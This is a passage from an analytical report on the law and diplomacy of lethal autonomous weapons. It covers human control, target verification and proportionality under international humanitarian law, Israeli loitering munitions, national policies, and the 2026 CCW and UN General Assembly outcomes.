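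People can exercise adequate control in advance if the facts behind their decision are likely to remain true until the strike. Over empty sea, those facts may hold for hours, so constant supervision would add little. In a town, they may change within minutes, so either someone must be able to stop the attack or the weapon must strike before the assessment is out of date. This is a practical standard, and the law may also require someone to verify the particular target.

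The United States and Russia forced the removal from the final text of a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, notes that the newspaper relied on anonymous sources. On the day of adoption, Türkiye stated its understanding that "control and human judgment" did not require constant direct control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript.

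### Critical functions or the whole life cycle

The *life-cycle approach* spreads control across a weapon's design, testing, purchase, use and review, whereas the 2018 proposal attached control to the critical functions. Britain is among the strongest supporters of the life-cycle approach, and told the final session that a narrow focus on responsibility at one point in the cycle would miss important forms of governance.

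Many mistakes an autonomous weapon can make begin long before launch. If engineers trained its software without pictures of farm lorries, a supervisor with ten seconds to notice the resulting error is a poor substitute for better training data. In its August 2026 paper, the ICRC strongly defended the specific measures for control in use, but it also wanted to preserve duties to test weapons in realistic and varied environments.

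People at different stages know different things. An engineer can measure how often a munition mistakes one radar for another, but cannot know that a family has moved into the building beside a particular radar. The commander may know about the family but be unable to fix the software. Neither good testing nor wider military planning can therefore replace a decision about the specific attack. A government that listed twenty approvals during design and none during use would have documented extensive human involvement, but only by people who knew nothing about the place being attacked.

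The approaches are compatible if duties across the life cycle add to the duties that apply to an attack and do not replace them. Norway proposed a sentence that combined the approaches. It allowed people to exercise control at different stages, but still required them to make the necessary judgements in the circumstances of use and to be able to act on them. Israel's alternative focused on the legal outcome and did not specify the decisions that would produce it. Under Israel's wording, an attack that complied with IHL by chance would apparently satisfy the paragraph, no matter how little anyone had known beforehand. Norway's rule is better because a commander has to decide before knowing the outcome.

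The functional test is still useful within a life-cycle approach because it helps identify which design decisions matter most. Engineers who set the match threshold shape target selection, so their work needs closer scrutiny than that of engineers who design the undercarriage.

### Vagueness, existing law and speed

Russia called the Geneva phrase subjective, and the United States said states interpreted such terms differently. South Korea wanted a footnote or a one-page explanation if the phrase remained. Cook, in *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper for the US Air Force's school for military lawyers, also finds meaningful human control of little use without refinement and proposes tests of time, geography and discernment.

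Article 36 replied that the phrase is "overarching shorthand" and that more specific rules on the weapon and its context give it substance. IHL also relies on open-ended terms, such as "feasible" precautions and "excessive" harm, which commanders apply using manuals, training and decided cases. Vagueness is therefore a good reason to specify the measures, as the United States recommended. But in 2026 Israel insisted that the list of measures was not a set of requirements for every situation, and said that the United States and South Korea shared its view. States can reasonably want flexible rules, but if they reject the general phrase as too vague and the specific measures as too binding, a treaty can contain very little.

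The United States also argued that neither treaty nor customary law contains a separate requirement of human control. Australia agreed, although it supported the phrase as a compromise, and Britain accepted the point but maintained that human control is essential to compliance. The ICRC answered that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Austria argued that new technology sometimes needs new law, citing the treaty on cluster munitions.

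The ICRC and Austria disagree about whether this duty already follows from IHL. If it does, a treaty would clarify it, and states that stayed out would still be bound. If the duty is new, it would bind only states that accept it. The drafters leaned towards treating it as specific to these weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair moved the phrase in December 2025 from the part on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to LAWS. On that reading, the American objection describes current law correctly but is not a reason against making a new rule.

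In 2016, Article 36 argued that without a requirement for substantial human control, human legal judgement could become so diluted that it meant nothing. Lawyers apply many of the rules on targeting to "an attack", and Article 36 was concerned that armed forces might interpret that term more and more broadly. If fifty munitions searching a province for a week counted as one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover all of them.

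The last objection is that human supervision fails when weapons act at machine speed. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from a committee of experts on robot arms control, distinguishes the fast, automatic reasoning people use to ride a bicycle from slower deliberation. Judging whether expected deaths are excessive takes deliberation, which a person cannot do in three seconds.

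This is a strong objection to relying on supervision alone, but the SIPRI and ICRC framework also includes limits on use and control of the environment, which have to be tighter when nobody can intervene in time. The crew of a ship or a base under missile or rocket fire can make them tight enough, for example by preventing the weapon from firing in the directions from which airliners come. Those who use a munition that searches the town for radars have no comparable excuse, because they choose when to attack and can usually wait until a person has had time to look.

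## Whether a target can be verified before the machine has chosen it

IHL already requires attackers to verify a target before attacking it. This duty comes from Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, and customary law also imposes it on states that are not party to the Protocol. Lawyers disagree about whether anyone can verify a target before an autonomous weapon has chosen it.

The article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". As far as is feasible, they must verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military objectives, not civilians, civilian objects or anything under special protection, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids the attack.

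### The four parts of the duty

Sari divides verification into four parts. For a radar on the back of a lorry, they would be:

1. *Gathering information.* Staff find out what the object is and what is going on around it.
2. *Judging reliability.* They decide how far to trust the photograph, the signal or the informant.
3. *Legal characterisation.* They decide whether the facts make the radar a military objective that the force may attack.
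4. *Individuation.* They confirm that the object the weapon is about to hit is the one they have been judging.

Only the third part is explicit in the article. Sari infers the first two from the word "verify", which means testing something against evidence, and the fourth from the phrase "the objectives to be attacked", which refers to particular things.

Most of his argument depends on the fourth part, which he supports with court decisions. After the wars in Yugoslavia, an international tribunal tried the commander Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. In another case, appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful just because they took place in a certain kind of zone. These cases show that a general belief about an area is not enough, but they do not settle what the rule requires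 when the weapon can distinguish between objects in the area, because the weapons in those cases could not.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking into account both humanitarian and military considerations. The drafters rejected a stricter version that would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified a military objective. An attacker who checks properly and is still wrong has therefore not broken this rule.

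States disagree about how certain an attacker must be. Under Norway's military manual, a target must be more likely than not to be lawful, while the manuals of France and Spain require reasonable certainty. In the earlier example of a munition that adapted to tarpaulins, 66 per cent of the objects it flagged were launchers at first and 33 per cent after it adapted. A rate of 66 per cent would satisfy Norway's test but would hardly amount to reasonable certainty, and 33 per cent would fail both tests. Sari doubts that any fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required should depend on what the attacker stands to gain and how much harm a mistake would do.

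### The ICRC's argument

The ICRC maintains that people can meet the duty for an autonomous weapon, but only under narrow conditions. Its argument has four steps:

1. People must judge whether an attack is lawful, and cannot delegate that judgement to a machine.
2. Once someone has activated it, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention.
3. People must therefore judge every possible strike by the time of activation, whatever might trigger it, across the whole area and period of operation.
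4. Nobody can do this unless the possible strikes are limited in variety, so there must be strict limits on targets, area and time.

The fourth step explains why the ICRC wants to restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature. A weapon that detects the sonar signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to respond to a merchant ship. But one that detects utility trucks that soldiers have borrowed may well strike a truck of the same model carrying fleeing civilians, and no one can rule this out in advance.

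The second step is too strong if "without human intervention" means that people can do nothing after activation. The ICRC reports that people supervise almost all autonomous weapons in use. A supervisor who can see what the weapon is about to hit and stop it does part of the verification after activation, and the ICRC recommends such supervision. It also holds that attackers should keep gathering information during an attack where feasible, and that instructions issued beforehand are not sufficient precautions on their own. Its claim that people can make legal assessments only before activation therefore fits unsupervised weapons better than the supervised weapons it wants states to use.

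The conclusion still holds as a minimum requirement, because a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will strike should not launch it in the hope that a supervisor will catch any mistakes.

### Sari's reply

Sari argues that judging all possible strikes in advance cannot complete the verification:

1. The duty attaches to the particular person or object that the force will attack.
2. At activation, the weapon has not yet chosen a particular person or object.
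3. Nobody can therefore fully meet the duty at activation, and it continues until the weapon has identified its target.

Sari argues that if only people may make the judgements that verification requires, and the last of those judgements must wait until the weapon has found a possible target, then no autonomous weapon can be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. He thinks they must therefore give up the claim that people can never delegate a legal assessment to a machine.

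The ICRC's supporters could answer that a judgement about all the possible targets covers whichever one the weapon selects. Suppose patrol aircraft have watched an area of sea all morning and identified the only three ships there as enemy warships. An officer who sends a munition to attack one of them does not need to know which one it will select, because all three are lawful targets.

This answer works only because someone has already looked at each ship. The three ships may then count as a "specific group of targets", which would take the munition outside the Geneva definition. In a valley where nobody has examined the vehicles, the claim that "everything the weapon matches will be a launcher" is a forecast. The forecast may be good enough to justify a launch, but it does not verify the vehicle that the weapon finds. Sari's third step therefore holds for weapons that actually search for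 their targets.

This does not mean that the machine must take over the legal judgement. SIPRI (2021) describes a middle position in which only people exercise legal responsibility, but they may, and perhaps should, rely on technical systems when this makes unlawful harm less likely. An officer who uses a thermal camera to check a target has not delegated the duty to the camera. Sari similarly argues that people may choose their instruments under the article, but he goes further and would let a machine carry out all four parts in some circumstances.

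The wording of the Protocol does not settle how far people may delegate to machines. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. Sari adds that the French text, "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", is not confined to natural persons. These are weak grounds for delegation, because the diplomats who finished the text in 1977 were deciding which officers should bear the duty, not whether software could. For the same reason, the words "those who plan or decide" give the ICRC's position little support. The guiding principles of 2019 require states to retain human responsibility, but SIPRI notes that they leave open how far people may rely on machines to meet that responsibility.

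### Is matching a technical or a legal act?

The ICRC accepts that machines may carry out technical tasks, but holds that only people may decide whether something is a military objective. Sari doubts that the technical tasks can be separated from that decision. A weapon that compares a signal with a library and requires a certain level of confidence is gathering information and assessing its reliability, which are both parts of a legal duty.

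A police breath test, for example, measures alcohol but does not interpret the law. Lawmakers decided beforehand that driving with a reading over the limit is an offence. The device cannot detect whether somebody forced the person to drive, so if that matters, a court has to decide it.

Matching a target is a technical act when people have already settled everything the law requires them to know about an object that matches. If they have left something open, the match does not answer the legal question, and a weapon that fires anyway does so as if the question had been settled.

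How much can be verified in advance depends on the target. Under the Protocol, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A working enemy tank nearly always meets both conditions. But a tank that burned out yesterday may still match the target profile, although destroying it would offer no military advantage. With a lorry that soldiers sometimes use, the same problem arises in almost every case, because its shape does not show who is using it today.

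The Protocol also presumes that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, are civilian in case of doubt. Sari argues that a machine respects this presumption if it holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a level that a reasonable commander would accept. That is true only of doubt about whether the object matches the target description. Software can identify a certain model of lorry with 99 per cent confidence and have no information about whether soldiers or a family are inside. A higher threshold would not help, because the confidence score does not measure who is in the lorry.

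### What counts as one attack?

Many of the rules apply to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition does not specify when an attack begins, or whether several strikes after one launch count as one attack or more.

How attacks are counted affects proportionality. Suppose an armed drone searches on its own for two hours and fires three missiles at three radars. The first two radars are important and stand in empty fields. The third is a minor one beside a block of flats, and the strike on it kills 12 residents. A commander can weigh the 12 deaths against the loss of all three radars if the whole flight is one attack, but must weigh them against the loss of the minor radar alone if each strike is a separate attack.

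The ICRC counts a separate attack each time the weapon selects and engages a target. It lets commanders consider several strikes together only if they belong to a finite, coordinated operation, such as one against a single air-defence system. This limit is sensible because, without it, a commander could excuse a bad strike by letting the weapon operate for longer and hit more targets.

The beginning of an attack is more contested. According to Sari, scholars variously place it when the weapon is activated, when it identifies a potential target, or when it selects one or releases force. The ICRC chooses activation, so in its view the drone's three attacks begin together, although they end at different times.

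One of the ICRC's reasons for saying that the attack starts at activation is that people must make the legal assessments, and can only make them before activation. This is circular if someone then uses that starting point to prove that the assessments belong at activation. A better reason is that the CCW's protocol on mines applies several rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. But the same protocol requires measures such as fencing and monitoring to protect civilians from mines, so the comparison supports an early start to the attack without showing that people have met all their legal duties by then.

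A more serious disadvantage of treating target selection as the start of an attack is that a commander might argue that the rules on attacks did not yet apply at launch. Sari rejects any suggestion that this would excuse the commander, but the argument is harder to raise if the attack begins earlier.

If an attack begins when the weapon is activated, the law also protects civilians during the search. Article 57(2)(b) requires people to cancel or suspend an attack once they can see that the target is not lawful or that the attack would cause excessive civilian harm. This duty would then apply for as long as the weapon is searching, but it helps in practice only if someone is watching and can call the weapon back.

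### Harpy and SPICE-250

Two Israeli weapons show how the four parts can be divided between people and machines. Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars, searches for its own targets. Its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous" in a brochure, *HARPY* (2025). Palladyne AI, which markets the weapon, says on its own page, also titled *HARPY*, that users can launch it without knowing where the target is. Sari adds that Harpy automatically breaks off its attack if the radar stops transmitting.

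The SPICE-250, a guided bomb with a 75-kilogram warhead, uses learned images to recognise what its camera sees. *Rafael unveils new Artificial Intelligence and Deep-Learning technologies in SPICE-250* (Valpolini, 2019) reproduces an announcement from the bomb's maker, Rafael. According to the announcement, the pilot chooses a type of target in flight and allocates a target to each bomb, which then recognises it on approach. If so, a person has chosen the particular target, and the bomb only has to find it.

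Sari models a more capable, hypothetical weapon on Rafael's bomb. It would search an area for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery whose locations are unknown, classify what it detects, rank the matches and divide its attack among them. Rafael did not claim that its bomb could do this. In C4ISRNET's *Israel's Rafael integrates artificial intelligence into Spice bombs* (2019), a Rafael manager, asked whether the bomb would pick a second target if it could not find the first, said this was up to users and their rules of engagement. The article describes automatic selection of a second target only as a possible upgrade.

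The table compares the two real weapons, as their makers and Sari describe them, with the hypothetical one.

| Part of the duty | Harpy | SPICE-250 as Rafael describes it | Hypothetical search for several types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People choose the area and supply the signal library; the weapon detects signals | People locate the target and supply the images; the bomb's camera looks for it | People choose the area and supply the profiles; the weapon finds and examines the candidates |
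| Judging reliability | People set the required match; the weapon applies it to each signal | People assess the intelligence; the bomb scores the match | People set the required score; the weapon applies it to each candidate |
| Legal characterisation | People, for hostile air-defence radars as a category | People, for the particular target | People, for each category |
| Individuation | The weapon | People, before release; the bomb finds the target again | The weapon, which also ranks the targets and tracks the one it chooses |

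Sari considers Harpy's share of the duty modest for two reasons. Harpy recognises its target by the feature that defines the category, a hostile radar signal, and it strikes as soon as it has a match, so it doesn't have to track a target over time.

Both reasons need qualifying. A signal may show the model of a radar without showing who owns it. If two neighbouring countries have bought the same radar and only one is at war, a match does not establish that the radar is hostile. People have to exclude the other country's radars by keeping the search area away from the border. The automatic abort is useful only because some time passes between the match and the impact. The interval is short, but the radar may go silent or a car may stop beside it.

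The hypothetical weapon has more to do, since it must recognise a target from a learned image and then follow it until impact. The image is only a stand-in for the legal category, so its value depends on how reliably things that look like artillery are artillery. Sari also worries that a weapon that learns might change the category on its own. However, Rafael's text describes learning "ahead of the strike", and the manager described using recordings from earlier launches for future updates. Both descriptions fit retraining between missions better than learning in flight.

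Ranking targets also engages Article 57(3), under which an attacker who can choose between military objectives that offer a similar advantage must select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose the weapon finds two such objectives: a gun in a field, which it recognises with 93 per cent confidence, and a gun beside a clinic, which it recognises with 97 per cent. A program that ranks by confidence would choose the gun beside the clinic, but under the rule the attacker should choose the one in the field. People can write the ranking to put civilian danger first, but the weapon then needs some way to detect that danger.

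The weapon in Sari's hypothetical, which searches for several types of target, may soon exist. IAI's sales brochure *MINI HARPY* (2025) describes roughly such a weapon, a smaller munition with both a radar seeker and a camera, and claims that it can automatically search for and engage targets "of all types". The brochure does not explain how the munition chooses among them or whether a person confirms the choice.

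### Proportionality after launch

A strike on a verified military objective, such as a radar, is still unlawful if it would be expected to cause excessive harm to civilians nearby. Sari argues that nobody can assess proportionality until the weapon has chosen a target, because both the civilian harm and the military advantage depend on what it hits and where. In his view, the proportionality rule does not apply before then.

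The proportionality rule concerns harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause, and people can form expectations about a target they have not yet singled out. Suppose a commander knows where five enemy radars are, but not which one will transmit first and draw the munition. Four stand in empty fields, and the fifth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill about 20 people. The commander can assess the expected harm before launch without knowing which radar the munition will strike.

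A commander who uses the average, however, will get the wrong answer. If each radar is equally likely to transmit first, the expected number of deaths is 20 ÷ 5 = 4, which may seem acceptable for a radar, but each possible strike kills either nobody or about 20 people. The ICRC's demand that *every* possible strike be lawful rules out this averaging. If 20 deaths would be excessive, the commander has to keep the munition away from the flats or not launch it. If nobody knows where the radars are, the commander cannot draw up the list, and Sari's objection becomes much stronger.

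The military advantage can also change during the search. Suppose the aim is to open a gap in the enemy's air defences for aircraft that will cross at noon. Destroying a radar at half past eleven may protect the crews, but destroying it an hour later may achieve little while putting people in nearby flats in the same danger. A commander can set the munition to stop searching at noon, but an unexpected change, such as the flight being cancelled at eleven, is harder to plan for.

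### Three ways to make the remaining judgement

Sari identifies three ways to deal with what people could not assess before launch.

A person can check the target once the weapon has found something. This requires a radio link, which an enemy can jam, useful information from the weapon, and enough time to look, during which the target may move or switch off. The SPICE-250 sends video, and according to C4ISRNET, people can abort or redirect it until a few seconds before impact. Harpy would probably give an operator much less information. IAI claims that the Mini Harpy is the only loitering munition to combine a radar seeker with a camera, which implies that the ordinary Harpy has no camera. The ordinary Harpy's operator might see a matched signal on a map, but would need another drone to see the flats.

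The second way is to automate the judgement. Before launch, programmers would turn the legal test into numerical limits, for example no more than two expected civilian deaths for a minor radar and five for an important one. The munition would then estimate how many people are near the radar it has found and apply the limit. This needs no radio link and hardly any time. According to SIPRI, states such as the United States, Britain, Russia and Australia treat the limits of automation as a technical question, whereas others, including Switzerland and Venezuela, think such judgements are unsuited to any automation.

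Sari sides with neither camp on principle, but he thinks current AI is not sophisticated enough to weigh values in context, as proportionality requires. Fixed figures also go out of date. If the commander's side cancels the noon flight, the software will still allow five deaths to destroy a radar that no longer justifies them. And if the munition miscounts the residents, nobody is there to question the count before the strike.

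The third way is to make the weapon withdraw whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This avoids weighing lives against radars, but it gives up many attacks, and an enemy who learns of the rule can protect a radar by parking it beside a school. It also depends on the weapon detecting the civilians. Suppose 40 of 100 radars have civilians nearby, and the weapon detects them nine times out of ten but also raises a false alarm at a fifth of the other 60. It would withdraw from 36 radars correctly and 12 needlessly, and attack 52. Four of those 52 would have civilians nearby that the weapon had missed, and nobody would have assessed the harm to them. Sari points out that civilian objects are even harder to avoid than civilians, since most targets on land are near a road, a house or a power line.

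The ICRC's limits on area and time are an earlier version of the same idea, in which people decide before launch how to keep the weapon away from civilians. If the staff know the area well, this is safer than relying on the weapon's sensors, but it cannot protect a family that arrives unexpectedly. A force could use both methods and have the weapon withdraw from anything the staff did not foresee.

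The word "feasible" determines how much inconvenience an attacker has to accept. Sari thinks people must take part in verification where they can do it more reliably than the machine, unless the delay would be too great a military disadvantage. The ICRC argues that choosing an autonomous weapon does not excuse an attacker from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. Neither view would require a sailor to study each incoming missile, but both favour having a person help verify the target when a Harpy is over a town. Palladyne AI advertises missions of up to nine hours, and a munition that can search for that long can usually wait two minutes while someone checks the flats below.

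## How draft rules and national policies use the functional test

A definition by function only identifies which weapons the rules cover, so negotiators still have to decide what the rules should require of those weapons. Many governments negotiating in Geneva want a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts how armed forces design and use the others.

### The two tiers

In their November 2025 paper, Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland called this *two-tier approach* "widely supported". Anyone who applies it to a weapon has to answer three questions:

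1. *Is the weapon in scope?* If it does not identify, select and engage targets without human intervention, only the general law of armed conflict applies.
2. *Does it belong to a banned class?* If so, nobody may use it, however careful they are.
3. *Has the user met the conditions for the rest?* These may limit the targets, the area and the duration, and require testing and training.

The functional test covers both the Phalanx and a munition that seeks out people, because both choose and attack targets by themselves. A ban on only one of them therefore needs a further criterion. Human Rights Watch proposes a treaty that would ban weapons that always operate without meaningful human control, and weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to select human targets. The treaty would require all other weapons that select and engage targets to be kept under control.

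### What the September 2026 report bans and requires

The expert group's report outlines both tiers but includes little in the first. The table compares drafts from the summer of 2026 with the adopted text as the chair and delegations described it to a United Nations preparatory meeting the following week.

| Subject | Summer drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Ban | No separate ban |
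| Human control | Required, with four detailed sets of measures | Required, directly or indirectly, with some basic measures |
| Reliability, predictability, traceability and explainability | Required | Not mentioned |
| Material changes to mission or target parameters | A human must authorise them | No such duty |
| Legal review after someone modifies a weapon | Included | Left for later talks |

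The bans that remain mostly restate IHL, which already outlaws weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Delegates disagreed about whether the two tiers had survived. France and Spain said they had, while Cuba regretted that the text did not reflect them. Brazil said the group had diluted the language on prohibitions. All of them are partly right, because the report separates prohibitions from other measures but apparently prohibits nothing that was lawful before.

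The loss of the duty on mission parameters matters most for weapons that learn. Türkiye's statement on the last day suggested that part of this duty had survived, but Norway and France listed limits on changing mission parameters among the missing elements. The report therefore seems to contain no specific duty to ask a person before a weapon changes its own target profile.

The second, fuller tier requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and measures to reduce risk across a weapon's life cycle. People must stay accountable because they cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. Norway also welcomed the tier's attention to software bias. The ICRC thought the group had missed an opportunity by restating general principles instead of giving developers and users specific operational guidance.

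### The ICRC's two additions

The ICRC had asked for two further rules in August. Both would sort autonomous weapons by what they attack, which the functional test cannot do. It wanted a ban on developing or using LAWS "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with a target profile that represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty.

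This would not ban every autonomous weapon that kills people. A munition that recognises tanks would fall outside the ban because its target profile describes the tank, even though a strike would probably kill the crew. A munition that recognises a walking human with a rifle would be illegal, even if every person it struck turned out to be an enemy soldier.

The ICRC gives three reasons. First, soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender, so it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk violating IHL. Second, police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups or criminals could get hold of them.

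Limiting sentry guns to border strips that no civilian can enter would address the worry about civilians, but the guns could still fire on someone trying to surrender. Software might recognise raised arms, but it would have much more trouble with a wounded man lying still beside his rifle.

The second addition would restrict LAWS to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier drafts contained this restriction, but the July draft did not. It would put an army at a disadvantage if its enemy drives ordinary pick-up trucks. It would matter less for bridges and buildings, because they stay in one place and an officer can choose a particular one. A weapon sent to destroy that target falls outside the definition of LAWS anyway. The restriction would therefore mainly limit searches for civilian-type vehicles, where a match is the weakest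 evidence of who is inside.

The two rules also work together. The maker of a munition programmed to find motorcycles could argue that the first rule allows it, because its target profile is not a person. The second rule would still forbid the attack, since a motorcycle is not military by nature.

### What national policies require

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies. Under the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon at each of two stages: before formal development begins and before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, along with the research under secretary in the first and the acquisition under secretary in the second.

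They must check, among other things, that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The weapon should also complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intends. If it cannot, it should stop or get further instructions from its operator.

Several kinds of weapon skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode designed to work autonomously;
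- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only objects;
- supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles in the same way;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, though not the legal review.

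The exemptions show how a government can combine a broad functional definition with lighter rules for weapons it trusts. The Phalanx is autonomous under the directive, but in its usual role it needs no senior approval. The directive also distinguishes people from objects, as the ICRC does. A supervised gun that selects people is not exempt, but the directive does not ban it.

The next table applies the different rules to five cases. The first is a supervised gun and the others are invented munitions or missiles.

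| Weapon and target | September 2026 report | With the ICRC's additions | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun, incoming missiles | In scope, lawful if the crew meets the conditions | The same | Exempt from senior review |
| Loitering munition, any enemy radar in an area | In scope, lawful if users meet the conditions | The same | Senior review |
| Loitering munition, any armed person in an area | In scope, no specific ban | Banned | Senior review |
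| Loitering munition, any pick-up truck of a type fighters use | In scope, no specific ban | Use forbidden | Senior review |
| Missile, one tank chosen by the gunner | Out of scope | Out of scope | Exempt if it has no autonomous mode |

Britain relies on a general standard instead of setting a procedure for particular classes of weapon. In its 2022 policy on defence AI, the Ministry of Defence accepted that weapons may identify, select and attack targets, but only with "context-appropriate human involvement". That can mean watching the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand. Because the policy is flexible about when people are involved, it would allow a munition to search for radars by itself if someone had set suitable limits.

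France separates full from partial autonomy. In 2021 the French defence ministry's ethics committee advised it to renounce lethal weapons that can change their own operating rules beyond a set framework and act without any assessment by military command. The committee accepted weapons to which commanders assign tasks in the critical functions, including identification and engagement, within limits of time and space. A radar-hunting munition with a fixed library would be permitted. France therefore distinguishes among weapons that select targets, according to whether the command still sets the rules.

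In 2018, by contrast, Belgium's parliament passed a resolution asking the government to ensure that Belgian forces never use "killer robots", and to work towards an international definition of them. This sounds firmer than Britain's or France's promises, but which weapons it covered in practice depended on a definition that did not yet exist.

In 2022, China said that an autonomous weapon is acceptable only if people can always suspend it. Taken literally, this requirement is stricter than the US directive, because nobody can suspend a munition that has lost its radio link. But China has published no review procedure comparable to the American one, so outsiders can hardly tell whether its weapons meet the requirement.

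Russia would let each state choose its own forms of human control, and its working definition has been much narrower than the one used in the Geneva talks. In a 2019 paper to the expert group, Russia described LAWS as fully autonomous uncrewed machines "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any operator involvement. A loitering munition destroys itself in its attack, so Russia could call it ordnance and exclude it from the definition. By joining the consensus in 2026, Russia accepted a description that covers such munitions, at least for the purposes of the talks.

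### Agreeing on the definition but not on a treaty

The United States, which favours voluntary norms over a treaty, praised the new characterisation as flexible and clear. Türkiye accepted the same text but, according to a United Nations transcript, told the closing meeting that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument or form the basis of one. The governments could agree on what the weapons are partly because they had not agreed on what would follow.

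States that want a treaty treat the report as a starting point. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting that without legal clarity, many national approaches and interpretations could undermine the law. Under the policies above, for example, two allies could fly the same munition in the same operation, one after a review by senior officials and the other under a general standard of human involvement. New Zealand added that a treaty would create common obligations and last longer. The ICRC wanted negotiators to settle the missing bans during the talks rather than use them as a reason for delay.

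Other governments were more flexible about form. Switzerland wants a binding instrument but would accept a mix of legal and political commitments. Norway wants the goals to include binding rules and would add practical guidelines. France was willing to negotiate but would also accept any mandate that everyone could support.

Singapore made the best practical case against moving too soon. It said many states see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that one would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. Recent withdrawals from the mine ban treaty give this argument some support. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in 2025, followed by Finland and Poland in early 2026, because they feared Russia, which had never joined. But most members stayed, and an agreement that the strongest states accept because it imposes no new obligations on them would not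 protect anyone either.

Russia still considers international humanitarian law sufficient. The United States says the experts need more time to work out how existing law applies, and wants states to share information about their practice voluntarily. India prefers further deliberation to immediate negotiation, and warned against stigmatising the technology or impeding legitimate research.

If existing law already required everything in the draft, opponents would have little to lose from a treaty that restated it. Their resistance to wording on predictability suggests that they expect at least some of the new rules to constrain them. The American request for time is more reasonable on technical questions, such as when a software update calls for a new legal review, but it isn't clear why states couldn't answer those questions while negotiating a treaty.

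### The November 2026 review conference

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, a five-day meeting that ran overnight into Saturday, 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. They wanted to finish negotiating it within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in *The Guardian*.

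They did not get their mandate. The legal news site Jurist reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and others prevented it, with Russia raising procedural objections as well as its usual legal ones. Delegates instead approved a final document that gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument. The group will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

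News outlets described the result very differently. Bot Mutiny reported in its headline that the talks had collapsed, while The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026) led with the decision to start drafting. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) called the agreement watered-down. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, and his government defended the agreement as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

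The new mandate allows the group to draft an instrument, whereas until 2026 it could only formulate elements of one. The two-year term meets part of the United States' September request for several years, more meetings and specialist subgroups. But the group still works by consensus, so any party can block wording in 2027 and the decision to make it a treaty in 2028. States that want binding rules may have to weaken the text to keep their opponents in the negotiations, without knowing whether those opponents will ever agree to be bound.

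States could also start negotiations through Article 8 of the convention, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out. Under Article 8, a state can propose a protocol in writing, and if a majority of the parties agree (currently 65 of 128), the UN must convene a conference open to all states. A single state could not veto the start of these negotiations, but it could perhaps still veto the resulting protocol, because Article 8 also says that states adopt new protocols in the same manner as the convention, which they adopted without a vote in 1980.

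### The General Assembly vote

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so Russia and the United States cannot block its resolutions. In autumn 2026, 163 states voted for its latest resolution on autonomous weapons, according to the campaign Stop Killer Robots (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). The year before, a committee voted on a similar resolution, with 156 in favour, 5 against and 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025).

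These resolutions are not binding, and a state can vote for one without committing to a treaty. The 2025 text called on the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiations". This helps explain why counts of supporting states vary so much. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that had expressed support for a binding instrument in any forum by August 2026. At the review conference it counted 98, which Jurist describes as states supporting or open to negotiating one.

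Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) records that only Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed the 2024 resolution. Another 15 states abstained, including China, India, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine. Many of the states that opposed or abstained have invested heavily in military AI, so they matter more than their number suggests. A General Assembly majority can show that most governments want rules, but it cannot make these states follow them.

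### Could anyone check?

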